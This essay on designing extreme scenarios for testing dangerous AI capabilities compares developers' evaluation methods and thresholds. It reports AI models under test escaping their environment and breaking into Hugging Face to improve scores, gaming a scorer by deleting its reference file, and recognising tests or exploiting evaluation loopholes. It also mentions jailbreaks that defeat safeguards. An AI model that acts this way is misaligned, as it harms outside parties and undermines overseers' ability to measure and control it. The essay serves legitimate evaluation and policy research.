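# Specifying extreme scenarios for testing dangerous AI capabilities, and comparing the results across developers

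## What a test scenario is and why results are hard to compare

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Most concern cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers test their own models before release. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also test models, as do a few dozen outside organisations, many of them non-profits.

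Companies use the results to decide whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, such as refusals and filters on inputs and outputs. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from public release over cybersecurity concerns. A regulator who reads two developers' results would like to know which model is more dangerous, but usually nobody can tell from what the developers publish.

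The practice took its present form in 2023 with *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, by Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres. The paper proposed that developers test for abilities that could lead to tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It listed nine such abilities, including hacking, weapons acquisition and deception. It also warned that evaluators would miss threats nobody had imagined, and that people might trust the results too much. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran such tests on the company's Gemini models. According to *ANCHOR* (2026), a later paper on auditing AI agents, the tests covered five areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (roughly, a model's ability to spread and sustain itself), self-reasoning, and chemical,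 biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Models have become much more capable since then. *Gemini* (2023), Google's report on the first models of that name, found that the best of them solved entry-level hacking puzzles but struggled with longer exploration and planning. In *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google still placed its newer model below every level at which its policy calls for stronger protection, but found that it could help much more with cyberattacks and began testing more often. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its cyber evaluations had escaped the isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Carter Musheno describes the incident in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

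### From threat model to decision

A published result depends on a series of choices. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reduces the series to four steps: identify the ways a model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for them, try to get the model to do those tasks, and act if it succeeds. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed version for cyberattacks, written as a structured argument in which each claim is supported by more specific ones. It also gives objections that could defeat many of the claims.

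A test scenario starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, how they might do it, and where an AI model would help. Evaluators can miss an entire route to harm at this stage, because they cannot test for an attack that none of them has thought of. Goemans and colleagues add that governments keep some methods of attack secret, so a developer may need a national security agency's help to learn what to look for.

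A scenario is one concrete case drawn from the threat model, with an actor, resources, a target and an outcome. In the example that Goemans and colleagues use, a technically minded person without security expertise finds and exploits weaknesses in critical national infrastructure, and does it as well as a security apprentice would because the model helps. A scenario's severity depends on how capable, well resourced and persistent its actor is, and on how large the harm is. The baseline is what the same actor could achieve without the model, and uplift is the model's improvement over that baseline.

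Musheno compares an actor's existing money, training, equipment and staff to rungs already in place on a ladder. The same model helps a student and a state laboratory by very different amounts, so a test built around one actor leaves the others unexamined. Goemans and colleagues advise developers to test at least the easiest scenarios, reasoning that a model which cannot help with basic attacks is unlikely to be of high concern in other scenarios. That inference is doubtful, because a model that cannot guide a beginner through a whole attack may still save a specialist weeks on one part of it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) similarly warns that developers who do not account for expert attackers may underestimate the risk.

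Evaluators cannot act out most scenarios, so they use a proxy task, a safe and measurable substitute for the harmful act. In biology, this may be a set of questions about laboratory troubleshooting. For hacking, it is often a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the solver must find a string of text hidden in a target system, or an exercise on a cyber range, a simulated computer network where testers can try attacks without touching real systems.

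How much of the scenario survives in the proxy varies a good deal. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a guide from the developers' industry body, covers three common approaches:

- A relative assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model that the developer already considers safe.
- A bottleneck assessment tests a particular skill that experts believe holds attackers back.
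- A threat simulation puts people through a long stretch of the scenario, some with the model and some without, and compares how often they succeed.

A model's failure on a proxy task shows that it cannot bring about the harm only if every route to the harm requires that task. Any route that avoids the task remains untested. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify assuming that no such route exists for human misuse, provided they understand the routes as well as the attackers do.

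A proxy can also be too easy. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. He also cites a trial with 153 participants, which found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on completing multi-stage laboratory work. An evaluator who scored written protocols and one who scored laboratory work could have reached opposite conclusions.

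The score depends on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. It also depends heavily on the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act during a test. Repeated attempts alone can change the score a lot. Suppose a model solves a task in 2 percent of attempts, each independent of the others. Its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.98^*k*, or about 10 percent for five attempts and 87 percent for a hundred. Zhang asks which of those two numbers better fits the time and money an attacker has, and finds that many developers' policies describe the attacker in too little detail to answer.

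To judge whether a score calls for action, someone has to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger protection. Goemans and colleagues want to base it on a human baseline, which is what people of different skill levels score on the same tasks without the model. Without a baseline, a score of 60 percent does not correspond to any definite level of harm. They concede that even a careful baseline may be inaccurate, because volunteers in an experiment do not have an attacker's motives or practical constraints.

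The last step is deciding how to respond to the results. Some companies' policies require a fixed set of safeguards once a threshold is crossed, while others call for a second assessment of the risk that remains with safeguards in place. This step tends to leave out uncertainty. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as either true or false, although a developer's confidence in it would be a matter of degree.

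### Why a failed attempt proves less than a success

Evaluators know that a model can do a task if it completes it, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with the methods they used.

A model's score *s*(*h*) depends on the test set-up *h*, which is a particular combination of prompts, tools, harness, number of attempts and extra training. The model's ability at the task is the highest value of *s*(*h*) across all the set-ups that anyone could build. Evaluators only have time to test a few set-ups, and no score they measure can exceed that maximum, so each score is a lower bound on the model's ability.

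Barnett and Thiergart's *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a case from the same year in which a test result fell far below what the model could do. On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of hacking tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5 percent of the buffer-overflow weaknesses (a common kind of memory error). Researchers on a project called Naptime then gave the same model a better harness, and it exploited 71 percent on a single attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

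Negative results still provide some evidence when the concern is human misuse. Evaluators then need the highest score only among the set-ups that the actor in the scenario could build, which are far fewer than all possible set-ups. If they have a version of the model without safety training, permission to train it further and better tools than the attacker, their failure to get dangerous help from it is some evidence that the attacker would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can plausibly outdo amateurs in this way but doubt that they can outdo a state, so a negative result is stronger evidence about a novice than about an intelligence service. They also point out that the evaluators' advantage mostly disappears once a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are public or stolen.

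The model's own behaviour also complicates testing. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought it very unlikely that models of the time could deliberately underperform on a test. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

Scores can also be too high. A model may have seen the answers in its training data, or it may cheat, as OpenAI's models did with information they took from Hugging Face in a break-in. Such a score is useless as a measure of the assigned task, though the break-in was itself proof of an ability.

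### Three conditions of comparability

Two results are fully comparable only if the scenario, the test conditions and the decision rule are the same. In an invented case, two developers, Alder and Birch, each announce that their new model is "below threshold" for dangerous help with cyberattacks.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | One novice with a free weekend | A criminal team with six months and a large budget |
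| Proxy task | Short capture-the-flag puzzles | A long run through a cyber range |
| Test conditions | Chat window only, five attempts, safety training left on | Full harness, a hundred attempts, safety training removed |
| Threshold | The model solves half the puzzles | The model doubles the team's completion rate |
| Result | 30 percent solved | 1.3 times the rate without the model |

Both announcements are true, but they do not support any ranking of the two models. Alder does not know how much its model would help an experienced team with good tools. It also cannot be sure that the 30 percent reflects ability, since the model may have refused some of the puzzles. Birch did not test whether its model helps novices. If the two developers exchanged models and repeated their tests, either might find that the other's model crosses the threshold.

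Two tests use the **same scenario** if they specify the same actor, resources, target and outcome. Zhang's master's project, a survey of twelve developers' published policies, found that some describe the attacker by education, time and budget, others use only labels such as "well-resourced", and several don't describe an attacker at all. Bank supervisors avoid this problem in some of their stress tests by assessing how every bank would fare under the same severe hypothetical event. The nearest equivalent for AI models would be a shared scenario specification, a written description of the conditions another evaluator would need to run the same test. Differences in scenario are the hardest to correct for afterwards, because no calculation can convert a measure of how much a model helps a novice into a measure of how much it helps an expert.

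**The same test conditions** means equal access to the model, and the same harness, number of attempts, time and scoring. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers may run and score even a shared benchmark inconsistently. The time allowed for testing also varies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release and narrowed its assessment to fit. A voluntary standard among evaluators puts the time an independent evaluation often needs at 20 business days or more. If developers disclose their test conditions, another laboratory can at least rerun the test under matching ones.

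**The same decision rule** means that the same result leads to the same verdict. Suppose Alder and Birch now agree on everything else, and both find that people finish the cyber range in 30 percent of runs without the model and 40 percent with it. Under Alder's new rule, a model crosses the threshold if people using it finish at least 35 percent of runs, so Alder's model crosses it. Birch's model does not, because Birch still requires the completion rate to double.

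Real policies differ in a similar way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's "High" cyber threshold, which is based on what a model can do, with Google DeepMind's, which is based on the additional harm to expect. It concludes that the same ability could meet OpenAI's threshold without triggering Google DeepMind's. The choice of baseline matters as well. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* criticizes many developers for measuring a new model against earlier AI models rather than against people working without AI, because each small step can then look acceptable while the total keeps growing. Of the three mismatches, this one is the easiest to undo, provided the developer publishes the underlying numbers. Any reader who has the 30 and 40 percent figures can apply either rule, or a third.

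## Choosing which scenarios to test

A model could contribute to a catastrophe in far more ways than anyone has time to test, so evaluators have to choose. Most published guidance describes roughly the same procedure. Evaluators list the outcomes they want to prevent and break each one into the steps an actor must complete. They then look for the steps where a model's help would change the actor's chance of success, and write scenarios around those. This works fairly well for harms that resemble past ones, but much less well for harms that evaluators didn't think to list.

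### From outcomes to scenarios

A list of outcomes needs a cut-off for severity. California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most advanced models, provides one. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, start with the decision that the test should inform. They wrote the paper at Irregular (then called Pattern Labs), a company that builds tests for AI developers and governments. In their example, an official deciding whether to allow an AI system's deployment worries that the system could help software developers with no security training attack critical infrastructure. If the country has no nuclear plants, the test doesn't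 need a nuclear scenario. If the official is worried only about attackers who already work at the infrastructure companies, skill at researching a target from outside hardly matters. That leaves the ability to move from one machine to others inside the network and do damage there. The paper's illustrative threshold is success in 10 percent of attempts.

Irregular also separates broad threat models from concrete risk scenarios, and its scenarios include a time frame. One of its threat models is that AI lets security experts build weapons that previously only states could build. In a matching scenario, an expert attacks a reactor out of personal resentment, using AI to build malware on a par with Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. Evaluators can work out from the threat model which abilities matter, but they need the scenario to judge how much ability is enough, because it specifies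 the target's defences and the attacker's deadline. *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, an earlier Irregular post, acknowledges that listing every threat model beforehand is often unfeasible and recommends refining the list while building the tests.

Analysts break an outcome into steps using two kinds of diagram borrowed from nuclear and aerospace engineering. An event tree starts with an initial event and branches forward as each safeguard works or fails. A fault tree starts with the final failure and works back to the combinations of causes that would produce it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) notes that analysts typically use the two together.

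How finely to split the attack path into steps is a matter of judgement. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) keep splitting until an expert could estimate each step, and leave out steps that the attack could succeed without. Small steps are easier to match to a test. But experts who estimate small steps may each picture a different way of carrying them out, so their combined estimates may not describe any attack that could happen.

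### Finding the steps that matter

Suppose a path to some harm has five steps, and an actor without AI completes them with probabilities 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. These are conditional probabilities: each is the chance of completing a step given that the actor has completed all the earlier ones. The chance of completing the whole path is their product:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.0216

A model's help has very different effects depending on where it comes.

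| Change | Chance of completing the path | Multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.0216 | 1.0 |
| First step rises from 0.9 to 1.0 | 0.0240 | 1.1 |
| Third step rises from 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.0648 | 3.0 |
| Chance of failure halves at every step except the third | 0.0513 | 2.4 |

Raising a step's probability of success from *p* to *q* multiplies the total by *q*/*p*. Since *q* cannot exceed 1, help with one step can multiply the total by at most 1/*p*, which is ten for the third step and about 1.1 for the first. An evaluator with time for one test should therefore usually test the third step. But as the last row of the table shows, a model that is useless at the bottleneck can still more than double the actor's chances by helping a little with every other step, and testing only the third step would miss this.

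Multiplying the chances of the steps gives the right total only if the actor needs every step. If there are two independent ways to complete the third step, each with a 0.1 chance, and the actor can try both, the chance of completing the step is 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19. The overall chance of success then nearly doubles without any help from AI. An analyst who overlooked the second way would underestimate both the danger and the number of things to test.

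A step can also be a bottleneck because it takes a lot of resources. Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who count any step that takes at least 10 percent of an attack's total resources as a bottleneck and measure how much AI reduces the resources it needs. The two definitions can identify different bottlenecks. A step that nearly always succeeds after six months of work barely affects the product of the steps' success probabilities, but a model that cuts the work to a week could make the attack attractive to many more people.

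### Expected harm

To include that effect, analysts multiply the chance of success by the number of attempts and the damage:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

With 50 attempts a year and $10 million in damage per success, the expected damage from the five-step path is 50 × 0.0216 × $10 million, or $10.8 million a year. A model that raises the chance of success at the third step to 0.3 triples this to $32.4 million. So does a model that makes no step easier but lets attackers make 150 attempts instead of 50. A test of skill at individual steps would detect only the first model. Murray and colleagues split the number of attempts into the number of actors and the attempts each one makes, because AI may draw in new attackers as well as speed up existing ones.

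Expected harm is an average, so very different risks can have similar values. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a $10 billion disaster has an expected harm of $10 million a year, slightly less than that of the invented path above. For extreme scenarios, the chance that damage exceeds some very large amount is often more useful than expected harm.

Attempts may also fail or succeed together. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary paper by two Federal Reserve authors, uses a similar calculation for an AI agent that takes actions itself, multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the damage spreads. They argue that when many agents run on the same underlying model, one fault can affect all of them at once, so having more agents does not spread the risk. Their numbers are illustrative, but the argument is a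 reason to include at least one scenario in which many copies of a model go wrong together.

### How experts supply the numbers

Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often keep quiet about successful attacks, so most of the numbers have to come from experts. The most detailed public attempt to estimate them for cyberattacks is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Murray, Quarks and colleagues, many of whom work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Its nine models range from phishing by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states. The paper takes the steps in each model from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics.

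The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts estimated one of the models, ransomware against a small company. The researchers described an AI system by the hardest task it could solve on a benchmark of hacking problems, and asked what each factor in the attack would be if criminals had that system. For each answer, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. With ten factors and five levels of ability, each expert gave 50 such answers. The experts then discussed their disagreements in an online workshop and gave a second round of estimates. A simulation repeatedly drew random values from those estimates to produce a range for the total.

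That process takes weeks or months, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different specialities for the other eight models. They compared its answers with the human ones on the ransomware model. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimates led to much larger increases in total risk, in places more than ten times as large.

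AI systems from late 2025 raised expected harm in seven of the nine models. Expected harm fell in the other two, which cover top-level espionage and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to simulated experts who predicted that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to the unusually narrow ranges they gave, so the decrease may come from the estimation method. The researchers advise using the figures to set priorities rather than basing decisions on their exact values. Even the priorities are uncertain, since eight of the nine models depend on simulated experts.

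In the five-step path, one uncertain input can change the result tenfold. If experts can say only that the third step's probability is between 0.03 and 0.3, the total could be anywhere from 0.0065 to 0.065. Errors at different steps may also compound instead of canceling out, because an expert who underestimates an AI system at one step will probably underestimate it at the next. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models treat their parameters as independent, usually without justification, although even five parameters form ten pairs that might be related.

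Expert review can at least catch gross errors. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, and he objected to all three. This test involved only one reviewer and one model, and it cannot show that the nine probabilities he accepted were right.

### Cutting the list down

Murray and colleagues define a scenario by its actor, target and type of attack. The categories in their methodology paper allow 560 combinations. To choose the nine they modelled, they favoured attacks that have been common in the past and removed combinations that seemed unrealistic or nearly identical to others, or where they expected AI to make a negligible difference. Four of the nine form two pairs that differ only in the size of the target, so they could see whether AI lets the same attackers take on larger and better-defended victims.

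These rules save a lot of work, but two of them fit badly with the purpose of the tests. The preference for common attacks favours those that already happen, while the concern about AI is largely that it will make new ones possible. The realism rule excludes hobbyists who attack critical infrastructure, because hobbyists generally cannot do it today, but that scenario is very close to what worries the official in Gekker and colleagues' example. A better rule would exclude a combination only if it would still be unrealistic when the actor had a much more capable model.

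Evaluators still have to turn each remaining scenario into a test that produces usable evidence. Gekker and colleagues want the task to be realistic, absent from the model's training data, and clear about which skill it measures and how its difficulty relates to the threshold. They also recommend a scoring method that suits the decision, and checkpoints so that a model that completes 90 percent of a task scores higher than one that never started. Some of these aims conflict. Cutting off internet access stops the model from looking up the answer, but it makes the test less realistic because real attackers have the internet. Gekker and colleagues also recommend some overlap between the tests in a set, so that one lucky or unlucky result does not determine the overall conclusion.

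### What developers publish

Few developers publish their scenarios. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against practices from older high-risk industries, and found that only Meta and xAI had published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. No company gave the probability or severity scores needed to rank scenarios, so readers cannot tell why a company tested one and not another. The review covers written commitments, which some companies have since revised, and companies may do more internally than they promise. SaferAI also produced this review, so it is not independent support for SaferAI's own approach.

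Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* starts with catastrophic outcomes and attaches threat scenarios to each. One outcome is the fully automated compromise of a corporate network that follows best security practice. In the matching scenario, an AI system carries out the whole operation to achieve a goal such as ransom. In April 2026, Meta announced a replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2*, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The new framework keeps the same structure and covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity, and loss of control. Meta bases the scenarios on threat modelling by its own staff and, in some cases, outside experts.

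Meta's list of threat scenarios also affects which models it rates as high risk. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, a model reaches the "high risk" threshold when its abilities could substantially contribute to any threat scenario tied to a catastrophic outcome. This is stricter than averaging across scenarios, because one is enough. But a model that could contribute only to a catastrophe missing from the list would not reach the threshold.

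### Working back from failure

A reverse stress test is one way to look for scenarios missing from a list. A bank assumes that it has already failed and looks for events that could have caused the failure, rather than asking how it would fare under a hypothetical shock. Fault trees are the nearest equivalent in AI risk modelling, and Murray and colleagues use a similar process to break an attack into steps. Unlike a reverse stress test, which leaves the actor open, their process starts after they have chosen the actor and the target, so working backwards adds detail to a scenario but doesn't find a new one.

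Suppose a developer releases a model after every test comes out below threshold, and six months later the model plays a large part in shutting down a regional power grid. There are several ways this could have happened:

- The attacker was a beginner whom the evaluators had dismissed as too unskilled to consider.
- Someone stole the model and removed its safety training.
- Three groups each used the model for one part of the attack, and none of them would have looked dangerous alone.
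- The grid operator had given the model access to its own systems, and no human attacker was involved.

Each explanation is a candidate for testing, and someone who began with a list of attackers could easily have missed the last two. Working back from a failure is most likely to find new scenarios when the failure requires several events that would each be tolerable alone. It also helps when the failure involves something the evaluators took for granted, such as their own safeguards. It adds little for a familiar crime like ransomware, where past cases already show most of the ways it happens, and it cannot help if nobody thinks of the failure in the first place.

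Evaluators can also search in both directions. Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that traces paths forward from a system's characteristics to harms in society, and back from areas of impact to the characteristics that would make harm possible. Murray and colleagues call the number of scenarios this generates potentially overwhelming. Evaluators then need a way to cut the list, and may remove the unfamiliar scenarios they set out to find.

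### Scenarios that nobody listed

Total expected harm is the sum over all scenarios, so an incomplete list underestimates it. In nuclear power and aerospace the shortfall may be tolerable, because engineers can specify most of the ways a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for general-purpose AI that operates in open-ended settings. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues acknowledge that entirely novel AI-enabled attacks would require a different approach from theirs. One reason is that they express uplift as a multiple of the baseline, and the baseline is zero for an attack that nobody carries out today, so the multiple is undefined.

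Some of the lists can be checked against a real event, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The actor was a group of OpenAI's models under test, the target was a company with no part in the test, and the aim seems to have been a better test result.

None of the nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues had published seven months earlier resembles this. All nine have human attackers, which is reasonable in a study of misuse. Meta's older scenario of a fully automated intrusion is closer in the ability it describes, but the example it gives of an attack's goal is ransom. The developers' broad risk categories were a closer match. Meta's framework of April 2026 names loss of control as a risk area. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's policy already tracked long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards as risk categories.

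Evaluators already knew that models could hack and that models would exploit a scoring system. Hacking had been on Shevlane and colleagues' list since 2023. Gekker and colleagues describe an AI system that evaluators scored on how closely its output matched a certain file. The system deleted the file, produced an empty output and received a nearly perfect score. Neither the nine cyber scenarios nor Meta's automated intrusion combines these behaviors by having a model attack an outside company to do well on its own test.

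Whether anyone foresaw the incident depends on how specific a prediction has to be. "Loss of control" covers it, but is too broad to lead an evaluator to any particular test. To be useful for choosing tests, a scenario must be specific enough to run, and neither of the two lists of cyber scenarios described the incident in that much detail. A reverse stress test might have done better. A developer that began with "an outside company has traced a break-in to us" would soon have asked which of its systems run hacking tools without close supervision, and cyber evaluations are an obvious answer, though one that is much easier to see after the event.

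Testers can also look for problems without a scenario in mind. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) advises developers to build scenarios from risks already in the literature and from open-ended red-teaming, in which testers explore what a model will do. In Stelling and colleagues' review, all twelve companies scored between 0 and 10 percent on commitments to find unknown risks this way. A few mentioned that red-teaming might reveal new risks, but none described a process for discovering new kinds of risk.

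A technique that ecologists use to count animals could give a rough idea of how many scenarios a list leaves out. Suppose two teams work separately, the first lists 20 scenarios and the second 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's scenarios. If it also found about half of all scenarios, there are about 30 in total. The teams have 25 between them, so about five are missing. The estimate is reliable only if the teams' omissions are unrelated. Two teams of security specialists would probably overlook the same things, and the true number of missing scenarios would then be higher.

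## Deciding how severe the scenario should be

After choosing a scenario, a developer still has to decide how strong the attacker is and how much is at stake. "Criminals use a model to break into a hospital's network" could describe a teenager with a free account, or a gang with a year's budget and its own modified copy of the model. The same model might fall below the threshold in a test based on the teenager and above it in one based on the gang. A developer that settles these details after seeing the results can therefore choose whether its model crosses the threshold.

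### What makes a scenario more extreme

The actor's skill, money and time are the most familiar dimensions. RAND, an American research institute, gave them rough numbers in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which sorts attackers into five classes. The weakest is about as capable as one person with general computer skills, a few days and up to $1,000. The third is comparable to about ten experienced security professionals with several months and up to $1 million. The strongest is a state operation with about a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion.

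Money and time help an attacker partly by allowing more attempts, but the number of attempts also depends on how the attacker reaches the model. Suppose each request to a hosted model, which runs on the developer's own computers, has a 2 percent chance of producing the help an attacker wants, and each failed request has a 5 percent chance of getting the account banned. The chance of success before a ban is then 0.02 / (1 − 0.98 × 0.95), or about 29 percent, even if the attacker never stops trying. Three accounts raise it to 64 percent. Nobody can ban an attacker who has a private copy of the model, so the earlier figure of 87 percent for a hundred attempts applies.

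Access to the weights also determines whether the safeguards matter. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that releasing or tampering with weights may let people remove any safeguards trained into a model or deployed with it. If the attacker in the scenario has the weights, a test with safeguards on measures the wrong thing. Testing without safeguards can also be right for a hosted model, because attackers may find a way of prompting the model that defeats them (a jailbreak). When Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, it reasoned in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that large numbers of people were more likely to reach an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft.

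Testing the safeguards themselves requires a separate decision about severity: how skilled the people trying to break them should be. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for jailbreaks. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it acknowledges that it may one day face attackers more sophisticated than this method can simulate. For its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, it set a goal of developing an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all those outsiders combined, and it recorded the goal as complete in October 2026. That is a demanding standard, but the outsiders are not equivalent to a state team working full time on the problem.

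Tools make a similar difference. Google tries to give the model it is testing the software and computing power that fit the scenario, but concedes that others may put much more effort into drawing out the model's abilities. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced a fixed rule, which included using 1 percent of computing power for elicitation, with a requirement to match the effort it expects from potential adversaries. The new rule makes more sense because it ties the test to the scenario, but an outsider could check the old one by looking at a single number.

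The last dimension is the scale of harm, for which published figures vary widely. California's SB 53 is at the low end, with a cut-off of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI defines severe harm in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic bases one of its thresholds on events comparable to COVID-19, which killed millions.

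These dimensions do not add up to a single severity score. Ranking a scenario in which an expert kills a hundred people against one in which a novice kills ten requires someone to decide how to weigh skill against harm. Some combinations are also implausible without an explanation. A novice is unlikely to steal a closely guarded model, so if the novice in a scenario has the model's weights, the scenario's writers need to specify who stole or published them.

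Making the actor stronger can even make a test less sensitive to the model. The figures below are invented.

| Actor | Success without the model | Success with it | Multiple | Percentage points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1% | 2% | 20 | 1.9 |
| Skilled criminal group | 30% | 45% | 1.5 | 15 |
| State programme | 90% | 91% | 1.01 | 1 |

The novice gains most from this model by one measure of uplift, and the criminal group by the other. A developer that tested only the most extreme actor, the state programme, would conclude that the model hardly matters, because that programme could already do almost everything. In tests of safeguards and security, by contrast, a stronger attacker always makes the test harder, and a defence that stops a strong attacker will usually stop a weak one.

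### The design-basis threat

Some regulators fix severity in advance. The Federal Reserve has a published rule for how deep the imaginary recession in its bank stress tests should be. Nuclear regulators use a description of an attacker, called a design-basis threat. The International Atomic Energy Agency's recommendations on physical protection (INFCIRC/225/Revision 5, 2011) define it as the characteristics of the insiders and outsiders against whom a site designs and evaluates its protection. The state assesses what real adversaries can do, and the operator must then show that its defences are good enough against the adversary described.

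The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines two design-basis threats in 10 CFR 73.1, one for sabotage that could release radiation and one for theft of material that could go into a weapon. The saboteurs are well trained and willing to die, may attack in several groups at once, and may have help from an employee. The definition also includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The public text leaves out details such as the number of attackers, which the Commission gives to operators in confidence. Since 2005, US law has required mock attacks on power plants at least once every three years to test whether operators meet the standard.

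The definition also limits what the operator has to do. Under a separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, a plant does not need special protection against attacks by an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or another person, because defending against such an enemy is the government's job. When the Commission revised the design-basis threat in 2007, it left out a deliberate crash by a large airliner because it held that other parts of government were responsible for preventing one. But it later required the designers of new reactors to assess the effects of such a crash.

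The choice of limit depends partly on cost. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined an earlier revision in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). Commission staff had removed some weapons from their draft after hearing from the industry. The auditors thought this made it look as if the Commission had based changes on what companies considered feasible to defend against, rather than on what terrorists could do. Any common standard for AI would face the same pressure from developers, because they know the most about the models and would pay for the protection.

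### A common adversary for AI developers

Suppose a regulator told every AI developer to test against the same two actors. One is a person with an undergraduate science degree, $10,000 and three months. The other is a team of ten specialists with $1 million and a year. Developers could no longer get a reassuring result by assuming a weaker attacker than their competitors. Their results would still differ if they used different tools or scoring, but readers would at least know that the tests assumed the same attackers.

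The analogy with nuclear sites fits the protection of weights best, because a data centre, like a reactor, is a particular place that somebody might attack, and its defences can be assessed against that attack. Anthropic and Google already use RAND's framework to describe how much security they think a model needs. For models that could give low- to medium-resourced actors serious help with weapons, Google recommends security a little above the second of RAND's five levels. It reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be as good at stealing it as attackers in the middle of RAND's range.

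Developers currently decide for themselves which attackers they need not stop. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders controlled by a state, from the security standard it then applied. It may have had good reasons, since few employees could steal a model and theft was not the main route to the harms it had in mind. But the exclusion did not make anyone else responsible for stopping those insiders. Under a design-basis threat, the government that set the limit would also have to say who deals with attackers beyond it.

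The division of labour is harder to copy for misuse, because a state can put soldiers or air defences around a reactor, but the target of an attack planned with an AI model could be any hospital or city. The state would have to handle stronger adversaries in other ways, such as controls on laboratory materials, better-protected infrastructure or intelligence work against hostile groups. If the government does none of this, the limit only allows developers to ignore their most dangerous users.

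Evaluators would also need several adversaries with different baselines, because a model can greatly improve a novice's chances while doing little for a state, as in the invented figures above. The regulator would have to keep revising these definitions. A novice with $10,000 can buy far more capable AI help in 2026 than in 2023, and a definition that lists only education, money and time would not capture this change.

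### Where four developers draw the line

No common adversary exists yet, so each developer writes its own thresholds. Comparisons of these thresholds go out of date quickly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. The current versions are Anthropic's 3.4, from July 2026, and Google DeepMind's 3.1, from April 2026. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* also dates from April 2026.

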